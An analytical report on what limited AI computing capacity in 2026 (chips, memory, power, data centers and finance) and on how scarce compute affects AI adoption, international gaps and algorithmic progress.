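The formula measures each input in megawatts of computing. If a company has less power than chips or building space, one more megawatt of power would bring in about $10 million a year at Patel's figure for rent, while one more megawatt of chips would bring in nothing. The company would therefore bid up the price of power and stop ordering chips. A shortage of money, by contrast, limits its orders of every input.

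| If the limit is | Prices | Rationing | Idle stocks | What buyers would pay extra for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips and memory sell for far more than they cost to make | Chipmakers divide output among customers | Powered halls without servers | Older chips, early reservations |
| Power | Connected sites and generators sell at a premium | Grid operators share out megawatts | Chips in storage, finished halls without electricity | On-site generators |
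| Buildings | Rents for empty halls and builders' wages rise | Landlords choose among tenants | Chips in storage, unused grid connections | Converted warehouses, night shifts |
| Finance | Interest rates rise and suppliers offer discounts | Lenders turn borrowers away | Unsold chips, approved sites that nobody builds on | Guarantees from stronger companies |

In April 2026, Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up with demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). AI companies also send users to smaller models by default, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. This evidence shows that computing is scarce, but not whether the cause is a shortage of chips, power or buildings.

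Comparing growth rates in energy capacity and chip production can also mislead, because AI can take a larger share of the electricity that already exists. Data centers use only 3–4% of the power on the American grid by Patel's estimate, so their supply could double while total generation barely changed. A Stanford course page calls energy the current bottleneck based on this comparison, with energy capacity growing by 15% a year and chip production by 45%.

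Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells for on-site power, surveyed data center developers and concluded that access to power is the biggest constraint, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. More than six in ten developers said they planned to supply their own power if the grid couldn't. Survey results depend on who answers, and developers would notice a power shortage first because they usually arrange the land and electricity while their tenants buy the chips.

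### Prices of chips and memory

New generations of chips normally make old ones cheaper. Patel calculates that an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027 if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted. Instead, he has seen private contracts at up to $2.40, though the typical rent may be lower.

The H100 rental price is also an imperfect test because a rented H100 already has a building and a power supply, so its rent would also rise if new chips were plentiful but lacked either one. Memory prices are more useful because buyers pay for memory before it is installed. If chips were piling up in warehouses for lack of electricity, AI companies would have less reason to pay more for memory.

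Memory prices have risen steeply. In March 2026 Patel said that phone memory had risen from $3–4 a gigabyte to around $12, and that memory would take about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending that year. On TSMC's July call, Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's was 67.7%. In October Samsung, one of the three main memory makers, forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026).

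TSMC rations its wafers mainly by quantity rather than price. Wei said that customers couldn't survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase, and that TSMC works with them to divide its wafers among different kinds of processor. Its margin therefore understates the shortage. According to Patel, Nvidia got most of the 3-nanometer capacity because it placed large, non-cancellable orders earlier than Google or Amazon. He says Google then couldn't get enough of its own chips to fill its data centers, so it had to install many of Nvidia's. If he is right, Google had powered buildings before it had the chips to fill them.

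High prices could partly reflect hoarding, since buyers who fear a shortage order more than they need. TSMC's own inventory rose by 7 days to 87 days in the second quarter. The company attributed the rise mainly to the start of 2-nanometer production. That figure doesn't include chips in customers' warehouses.

### Chips waiting for power

In the best-known example of idle chips, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. He said this shortage had replaced the supply of chips as the company's main problem.

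A year later Microsoft was still waiting for buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company cut its planned capital spending from $175 billion to $170 billion because of late "third party capacity deliveries". The cut was only about 3%, and it is unclear from the phrase whether the outside suppliers were waiting for electricity, construction workers or chips.

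Other delays that autumn had clearer causes. Project Jupiter in New Mexico lacked a gas pipeline. The Texas pause held up 17 sites that had completed every other step with the grid operator, so those sites couldn't have used more chips. By May 2026, officials across the United States had also proposed at least 86 local moratoriums, according to ITPro.

The total number of idle chips is unknown. The Week quotes Asa Fitch of *The Wall Street Journal*, who found it curious that chipmakers weren't warning about delayed data centers. He suggested that they may not know how much capacity is under construction and how much is idle. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg warned that AI companies could in the future have too many chips and too few working data centers. In March, however, Patel said that nearly all the capacity big cloud companies were about to open already had buyers.

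When chips sit idle, it is probably because no one can deliver power soon enough, not because power costs too much. Doubling the price of electricity would add only about 10 cents an hour to the cost of running an H100, which rents for up to $2.40 an hour.

### Whether money is the limit

Anthropic's recent expansion is a useful test of whether lenders will finance AI computing. The company announced a $50 billion program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for the program.

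The largest part pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the equipment. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

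Broadcom's guarantee made borrowing cheaper. A guaranteed $24 billion portion of the debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year, or about 7% of a year's rent on a gigawatt. Anthropic could probably have afforded that, but the deal doesn't show that investors would have lent so much without a guarantee, since only 13% of the debt lacked one.

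Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings on Anthropic's behalf, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Money was easier to find than land with power, and the lenders committed it before construction began. Epoch AI points out that the developers supplied the scarce resource, sites with power connections, permits and equipment. Because several developers shared the work, Anthropic didn't have to wait for one company to acquire and build every site.

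Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the largest AI companies in the near term. That seems right for 2026 but less certain for later years. Broadcom and the lead investors want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If each gigawatt needed a guarantee of the same size, the total would approach $600 billion, although earlier guarantees would shrink as AI companies repaid their debts.

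The largest technology companies are also running out of spare cash. In June Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. It projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. In the first nine months of 2026 the five companies spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis described in the Financial Express article *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

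*Free cash flow* is what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* gives the third-quarter figures, which can be compared with the dates when Epoch AI expected each company to cross zero:

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI's projected crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
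| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet and Meta went negative earlier than projected, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Alphabet's result included a $5.2 billion European fine, though it would have been negative without the fine.

The easiest way for the five companies to free up cash was to cut share buybacks, and they have already done so by 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months, which leaves little more to cut. Money for further growth has to come from reserves, borrowing or share sales. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion. Meta planned to raise $95 billion, with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with a recovery by 2029. Phillips (2026)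 reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that investors are becoming warier.

Money doesn't seem to be the limit. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its spending plans for 2026 in October, and it blamed late deliveries. Memory and turbine makers are also charging more, whereas they would be competing for orders if buyers were short of money.

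Smaller companies such as Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips, have much less cash than Amazon or Microsoft. In its introduction to a panel of executives from the three companies, The Information describes capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck. According to Patel, suppliers refused to sign new deals even with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, then changed their minds after it raised more money.

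### How the bottleneck moved

The usual history of AI bottlenecks comes largely from Patel, whose firm sells data on chip orders and data center construction. Other evidence supports parts of that history.

| Period | Main shortage in Patel's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2023 | Advanced packaging | TSMC still called packaging a limit on its customers' growth in July 2026 |
| 2024–25 | Power and data centers | The Institute for Progress's 2024 forecast and Nadella's statement |
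| 2026–27 | Cleanroom space for processors and memory | TSMC's rationing, memory makers' profits |
| 2028–30 | EUV tools | None yet; ASML has expanded its plans since he made the forecast |

According to Patel, the industry first solved the shortages that were quickest to solve. Memory makers were late to expand. They had lost money in 2023 and stopped building new fabs. Demand then grew as AI models began to process longer texts, but Patel says prices took about a year to respond and construction took another three to six months to start. Since a memory fab takes about two years to build, he doesn't expect much new fab space before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, memory makers have little room for more EUV tools.

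The shortages overlapped more than the table shows. Packaging was still scarce three years after it first became a bottleneck, and Microsoft was still waiting for data centers in the year when chips were supposedly the main limit. A shortage can ease enough that it is no longer the worst one, but still continue. The EUV entry is one analyst's forecast and rests on the same uncertain assumptions as his estimate of 200 gigawatts a year.

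### A gigawatt site ordered in December 2026

Suppose a company orders a one-gigawatt data center in the United States in December 2026. It owns the land, has local building permits and starts every step at once. In one version it waits for a new grid connection, and in the other it uses gas engines. The durations below are illustrative round numbers that fit the lead times for each input.

| Step | New grid connection | On-site gas engines |
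|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | 24 months | 24 months |
| Chips and memory | 24 months | 24 months |
| Large transformers | 28 months | Not needed |
| Grid study, agreement and upgrades | 48 months | Not needed |
| Air permit, then engine installation | Not needed | 12 + 9 = 21 months |
| Engine delivery, then installation | Not needed | 18 + 9 = 27 months |
| Gas pipeline | Not needed | 25 months |
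| Final testing with full power | 3 months | 3 months |
| Full operation | After 51 months, in March 2031 | After 30 months, in June 2029 |

With a new grid connection, the grid study and upgrades determine the opening date. The buildings could be finished two years late without delaying it. The company should order its chips about two years later than everything else. If the chips arrived in December 2028 and sat unused until the end of 2030, they would lose 40% of a five-year working life, and the company would open with outdated equipment.

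With gas engines, the opening date depends on when the engines are delivered and installed. The pipeline would be ready two months before the engines, and the buildings and chips three months before. The opening would also be delayed if the pipeline ran more than two months late, or the buildings or chips more than three.

| Change | Opening with a grid connection | Opening with gas engines |
|---|---|---|
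| No change | March 2031 | June 2029 |
| Chips arrive after 12 months | March 2031 | June 2029 |
| Chips arrive after 36 months | March 2031 | March 2030 |
| The pipeline is a year late | March 2031 | April 2030 |
| A flexible connection saves 18 months | September 2029 | June 2029 |

Chips can therefore now be the main cause of delay for a company that generates its own power. With the flexible connection, the grid site would be ready almost as soon as the site that generates its own power. Transformers would be the next concern, because they would arrive only two months before the connection was ready.

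### Why both camps can be right

People who call power the bottleneck are often describing a single site, while Patel is describing the world's supply of chips. In the example, gas engines get one data center running 21 months sooner, but its chips come from the same fabs as everyone else's. If those fabs are full, the site receives chips that another data center would have used, so faster power increases total computing capacity only when chips would otherwise sit idle.

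A company can fly chips to any of its data centers with power, but it can't move a grid connection. A power shortage in Dublin or Texas can therefore stop local projects for years while companies install the chips elsewhere. Power becomes the worldwide limit only when no data center with power has room for more chips.

The limit also depends on the buyer. Microsoft has cash and has had chips in storage, so finished buildings help it most. According to Patel, Google had room for more of its own chips than TSMC could make. A small cloud company may have a site and a customer but no lender willing to finance the equipment.

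The main limit could change again in 2027 and 2028, when new 3-nanometer and memory fabs are due to open. If they open on time but grid connections are delayed, a shortage of powered buildings could become the main limit before a shortage of EUV tools does. Patel expects power to be a smaller problem by then. If memory prices fell while rents for installed chips stayed high, that would be a sign he was wrong, because buyers could get chips but would have nowhere to run them.

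## Whether scarce computing capacity slows the spread of AI to users

The chip shortage of 2026 left AI companies with less computing capacity than they wanted. It probably held back their heaviest users, such as programmers who run agents all day, more than the firms and people who had not yet started using AI. An ordinary chat answer takes little computing, and a firm that wanted a chatbot could usually get one the same day.

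### How many tasks the machines can serve

The spread of a given ability is limited by a product of two quantities:

tasks served = compute available for inference × tasks per unit of compute

The compute available for inference is what a company has left after training and research. The number of tasks each unit of compute can handle depends on the model, the hardware and software running it, and the length of each task.

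Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, and each unit can complete one task a day. Over the next year the company doubles its hardware, and better models cut the compute needed for the same task to a third. It then has 200 units that can each complete three tasks a day, or 600 in total, six times as many as before.

Now suppose that some customers switch to long-running agents, and that an agent task needs 50 times as much compute as an ordinary one. (The International Energy Agency's estimates imply that an agent request with reasoning uses about 45 times as much energy as a standard one.) If agents handle a share s of all tasks, the company can serve 600 / (1 + 49s) tasks a day.

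| Share of tasks that agents handle | Tasks served per day, up from 100 a year earlier |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| 2% | 303 |
| 5% | 174 |
| 10% | 102 |
| 20% | 56 |

Handing one task in ten to an agent is enough to use up the whole year's gain. The customers may still be better off, because one agent task can replace an afternoon of work.

Better training won't remove all of this extra computing. Epoch AI argues, in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, that harder tasks often need more steps by their nature. Agents also strain the hardware differently from chat. An agent that searches files or runs programs adds the results to its context, the text the model takes into account, and sends most of that text back to the model at every step. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, points out that the model's replies are often only a few hundred tokens long. Storing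 and rereading the context efficiently therefore matters a great deal.

Newer machines can run many more agents on the same amount of power. Forkast, a news site, reports that in Artificial Analysis' agent test, Nvidia's GB300 system ran about 91,500 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, roughly 20 times as many as the older H200. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as usually measured, by the chips' arithmetic speed, grew 2.6-fold. The usual measure therefore understates how quickly the supply of computing for agents is growing.

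### The price of a fixed ability

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because they follow different prices over different periods. Epoch AI tracked the price of matching scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and the fastest drops were too recent to show whether they would last.

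*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. This accounts for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps and can cost more per answer even when each token is cheaper. The paper's main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that AI prices, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The estimate uses 21,024 list prices and a capability scale fitted to thousands of benchmark scores. An index that followed each model's own price would have fallen by only 7% a year, because sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

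| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token to match a set score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | Cost of completing a task | Since 2023 | 13-fold |

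Zhu's figure is lower partly because it covers every listed model with benchmark scores, including many that offer poor value. But even the lowest prices in the same data didn't fall fivefold, which would be a drop of 80%. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell by 37% a year, and among those above the threshold for the top quarter, it fell by 57%. The different period and measure of quality probably explain some of the remaining gap.

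Buyers ultimately pay for finished tasks, so a 40% fall in the price per token saves them nothing if a new model uses two thirds more tokens per task. Zhu concludes that the data don't establish a fall in the price per completed task at constant quality, though they don't rule one out either. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier behind Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, too few to test that figure.

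Users can therefore probably buy last year's ability for much less, at least by switching to the best-value model, but those who always want the best model pay more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per run.

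### Why price is a poor measure of compute

A price includes the seller's profit as well as the cost of the machines. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a 50% gross margin on its GPT models, while Kimi K2.6 sells for close to its cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6, though it sells for 7.5 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove such effects by looking only at open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run. Competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost of the hardware. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they found a remaining reduction of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This is the best available estimate of the second quantity in the product above, so the example uses a factor of three. The estimate still assumes that profit margins on open-weight models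 stayed roughly constant.

A chip shortage can keep efficiency gains from showing up in prices. If the compute needed for a task halves while the rent on a chip doubles, the price of the task stays the same, even though the same chips can now serve twice as many tasks. Zhu's index fell steeply in 2025 but did not fall between January and July 2026. A chip shortage could explain this, but so could the lack of an unusually cheap new model in those seven months. Most of the 2025 decline came in a few months when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The 2026 estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%.

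List prices also differ from what customers pay. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and sellers charge less for text that the model has recently processed or for work that can wait. Most individuals pay a monthly fee, so their cost per task depends on how much the provider lets them use.

### Signs that supply limits use

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year, for a fixed model and prompt length. The number of tokens Google processed had grown about tenfold in a year, and so had an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View. Epoch AI concluded that demand was probably growing faster than supply.

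These token counts are weak evidence of unmet demand, because they only include tokens that customers received. If output grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, companies must have got about three times as many tokens from each unit of capacity. They could have done that by using smaller or more efficient models, or by leaving fewer chips idle. This threefold gain is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for algorithms, but the match may be partly coincidence, because tokens don't all take the same amount of work.

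Chat uses only a small fraction of the chips' capacity. Exponential View's total was about 5 billion tokens a second, including prompts. If users send eight tokens for every one they receive, the models were generating about 560 million tokens a second. Nvidia's newest racks alone could generate 20 billion a second when running Kimi K2.6 at that ratio.

Coding agents could use far more tokens. A Stack Overflow survey found that about 47% of developers used AI every day in mid-2025, which would be roughly 14 million of the world's 30 million software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI estimates included about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all 14 million daily users matched Meta's average, they would need about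 200 million output tokens a second. If they all matched Apple's limit, they would need about 4 billion. The racks could supply 6 billion a second with prompts of 25,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000.

The upper figure is unrealistic because it treats Apple's spending limit as normal use at every company. Long coding sessions could still exhaust the supply even if engineers elsewhere used only a fraction of that limit. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Hardware suppliers could not keep up with that rate for long.

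Anthropic's behavior suggests that it is short of chips. Besides imposing usage limits and suffering outages in April 2026, it has reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. It also uses Colossus 2, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Publications* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. Part of that money pays for training, so the figure doesn't directly measure the shortage for customers.

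Clear price rises are harder to find. Monthly prices for the major subscriptions mostly stayed the same, while companies added more expensive plans, such as the $200 ChatGPT Pro beside the $20 Plus. The average list price in Zhu's data rose by about 7% a year, but the models on sale also became much better. A lower usage limit at the same monthly fee raises the cost per task for anyone who reaches it, but this increase doesn't appear in list prices.

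Usage limits reduce how much people use AI more than how many people use it. A company short of chips can keep accepting new subscribers who ask a few short questions a day if it lowers the limits on its heaviest users. For someone trying AI for the first time, the main effect of the shortage may be slower answers or a smaller model.

### Signs that users are the slower step

The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The share grew by a little over a fifth in those eight months, while computing capacity, growing 2.6-fold a year, would have nearly doubled. If adoption follows the S-shaped logistic curve common to many technologies, half of American firms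 will use AI around the end of 2029.

This measure barely reflects how heavily firms use AI. A shop whose owner asks a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as a bank with thousands of AI agents. Employees may also use AI without their employer knowing or reporting it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an August 2026 survey with the polling company Ipsos, in which one in five American workers said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor.

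In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of surveyed companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These answers rely on managers' judgement, and a firm may need more than a year to see a return.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but that software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Programmers still have to review and test the code and decide what is worth releasing, and users' interest in new software is limited. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI often speeds up parts of a job that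 weren't holding it back.

The models' weaknesses also limit use. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI already had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

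The cost of computing doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to using AI for tasks that models can do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that current frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks they complete half the time. The cost per task has risen because models take on longer tasks, but it hasn't risen relative to the cost of human labor. A model that fails half the time would need two attempts on average, which brings the cost to about 6% of a human's. Even if the price of computing rose fivefold, it would be 30%. But someone also has to check which attempts worked, and for many tasks an employee's time will cost much more than the computing.

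### Whether more compute would have changed these figures

More chips would probably have raised the Census figure for AI use only slightly. Most of the 78% of firms that didn't use AI in July 2026 could have bought a subscription, and usage limits affect only firms that already use it. More chips might have increased adoption indirectly, because AI companies short of chips often give users a smaller model by default, and a manager who sees a weak model fail may not try AI again for a year.

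The effect on large firms could be bigger. A company that wants agents to handle customer calls needs enough computing capacity for its busiest hour, and an outage or a lower quota makes the service unreliable. Some of the 60% that weren't yet expanding their use of agents may have waited for this reason, but McKinsey's figures don't separate them from companies held back by poor data, legal worries or a lack of suitable tasks. If companies already using agents saw no effect on their profits, cheaper agents would have helped only where computing costs had cancelled out the gain.

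More compute would almost certainly have raised use among programmers, because usage limits directly affect people who run agents for hours. It would have had less effect on the output of finished software. If reviewers and testers were already at capacity, a larger quota would mostly have added to the code waiting for review. Agents could eventually do some of the review and testing, which would raise both the demand for compute and the number of releases.

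The shortage therefore seems to slow heavy use now and could slow wider adoption later. If every American firm used AI as intensively as the heaviest users do, today's chips would fall far short of demand. Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that planned computing capacity could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be work for them. That depends on how many agents each useful task needs. Running ten agents in parallel and keeping the best result takes ten times the compute of running one.

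### Compute gaps between countries

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and the remaining 18% to all other countries, according to Epoch AI, whose figures include Chinese-made chips. The United States therefore has about seven times as much as China, and about 30 times as much per person.

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows part of the reason. The table's figures for Horinger and Colossus 2 are for August 2026 and come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and its entry for Colossus 2.

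| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 H100-equivalents |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,180 |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | About $79,000 | About $32,000 |

Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity in August. By late November the share was closer to 5%, because Colossus 2 had kept growing. Horinger draws 18% as much power as Colossus 2 did in August, so Horinger's weaker chips explain a large part of the gap. Each unit of computing also costs about two and a half times as much at Horinger.

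Slow construction explains less. Huawei's first building opened 20 months after land clearing, compared with 16 months for Crusoe's at Abilene, although Huawei has added later buildings more slowly than Crusoe did. About 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly in use. The rest may be empty because of a shortage of chips or a shortage of customers.

Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main limit in 2026, when Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory. It expects that gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should widen from nearly 3 times to 9. Together, the 2028 gaps would leave Huawei producing about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

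Smuggled finished chips have already added to China's supply. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That amount is about half the estimated capital cost of Horinger.

A large gap in compute can mean a fairly short delay for a task that doesn't get any harder. Suppose computing capacity in both China and the United States grows 2.6-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed per task to a third each year. Each country can then serve 7.8 times as many of these tasks every year. With a seventh of the American capacity, China would reach the same number of tasks about a year after the United States, or the same number per person about 20 months after. The delay would be longer if export controls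 kept China's capacity from growing as fast, or if its companies used a larger share of it for training. It would also be longer for agents whose compute needs keep rising.

Open-weight models make access to AI capabilities much more even than access to chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2.6, but a ministry that wants to offer the model to a million civil servants still has to buy or rent the server racks to run it.

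The chips that serve ordinary users can be in another country. A question from Nairobi reaches a data center in Texas in a fraction of a second, so people in countries with almost no AI chips can use the same chatbots as Americans if they can pay. They lose access if the provider doesn't serve their country or their government blocks the service, and during a shortage they compete for capacity with customers who can often pay more. Countries that require sensitive data to stay within their borders need their own chips, and the buildings and power to run them.

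## Whether scarce computing capacity slows the invention of better models

A chip shortage can slow the invention of better models as well as their use, because research runs on the same chips. The size of the slowdown depends on whether researchers could keep making progress with the hardware they already have. This can't be determined from past progress, because compute has grown rapidly for as long as AI has been improving quickly.

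### How AI companies use chips for research

Every new model needs a final training run, but most research compute goes to other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments and models it never released. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of research compute at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

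Copying a competitor's ideas reduces the computing capacity a company needs, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that it probably can't make up for having a tenth as much as the competitor. A company that learned exactly how a new model worked would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the competitor would keep improving in the meantime.

For now, the leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world total grows. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so they can still outbid other buyers. They can also move chips from customers to research. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the leading companies could raise training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. A shortage may therefore affect users before researchers. But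 companies with a quarter of the world's compute can increase their share only fourfold, and after that their compute can grow no faster than the total.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Suppose a new method trains a model to the same ability with a third of the compute. A company can save the other two thirds, or it can use all its chips and get a better model, as if it had three times as many. Researchers therefore measure progress in *effective compute*:

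effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is often called algorithmic progress, though it includes better training data. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. It covers *pre-training*, in which a model learns from a large body of text. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete to estimate a 3.5-fold yearly gain.

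Other estimates are further apart. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including gains from *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold gain. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6-fold, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds about 2.1-fold.

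The last column of the table shows how much of the growth in effective compute comes from training compute under each estimate. The calculation uses a logarithmic scale and assumes that training compute quadruples every year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly efficiency gain | Share of progress from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Progress with data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold | 75% |
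| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training gains, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1-fold | 65% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 57% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute for a given length of task | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) | 53% |
| Epoch AI | All training compute for a given ability | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 38% |
| MIRI | Least compute anyone has needed to match a given ability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 25–33% |

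The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures how little compute later models need to match an existing ability. A company catching up can train on the output of a better model, which the first company to reach that ability couldn't do. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained this way, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Gundlach's estimate leaves out better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gain.

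The data are also poor. Companies often don't disclose training compute, and some estimates come from a line fitted to a handful of models. One such line implied a 30,000-fold gain in a year.

### Why the two are hard to separate

Some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16.

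They then extrapolated to the size of recent models and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which bring greater benefits at larger scale, accounted for 1,309-fold of it. All the other improvements together contributed only about 2.6-fold. On these figures, a company that had never increased its compute would have gained little from a decade of new algorithms.

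The extrapolation covers five powers of ten, and the experiments leave out post-training and better data. Judging by recent models, both can matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Researchers also need compute to test whether a new method works, and if the method helps only large models, the test has to be large. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to algorithms therefore also depended on having more chips.

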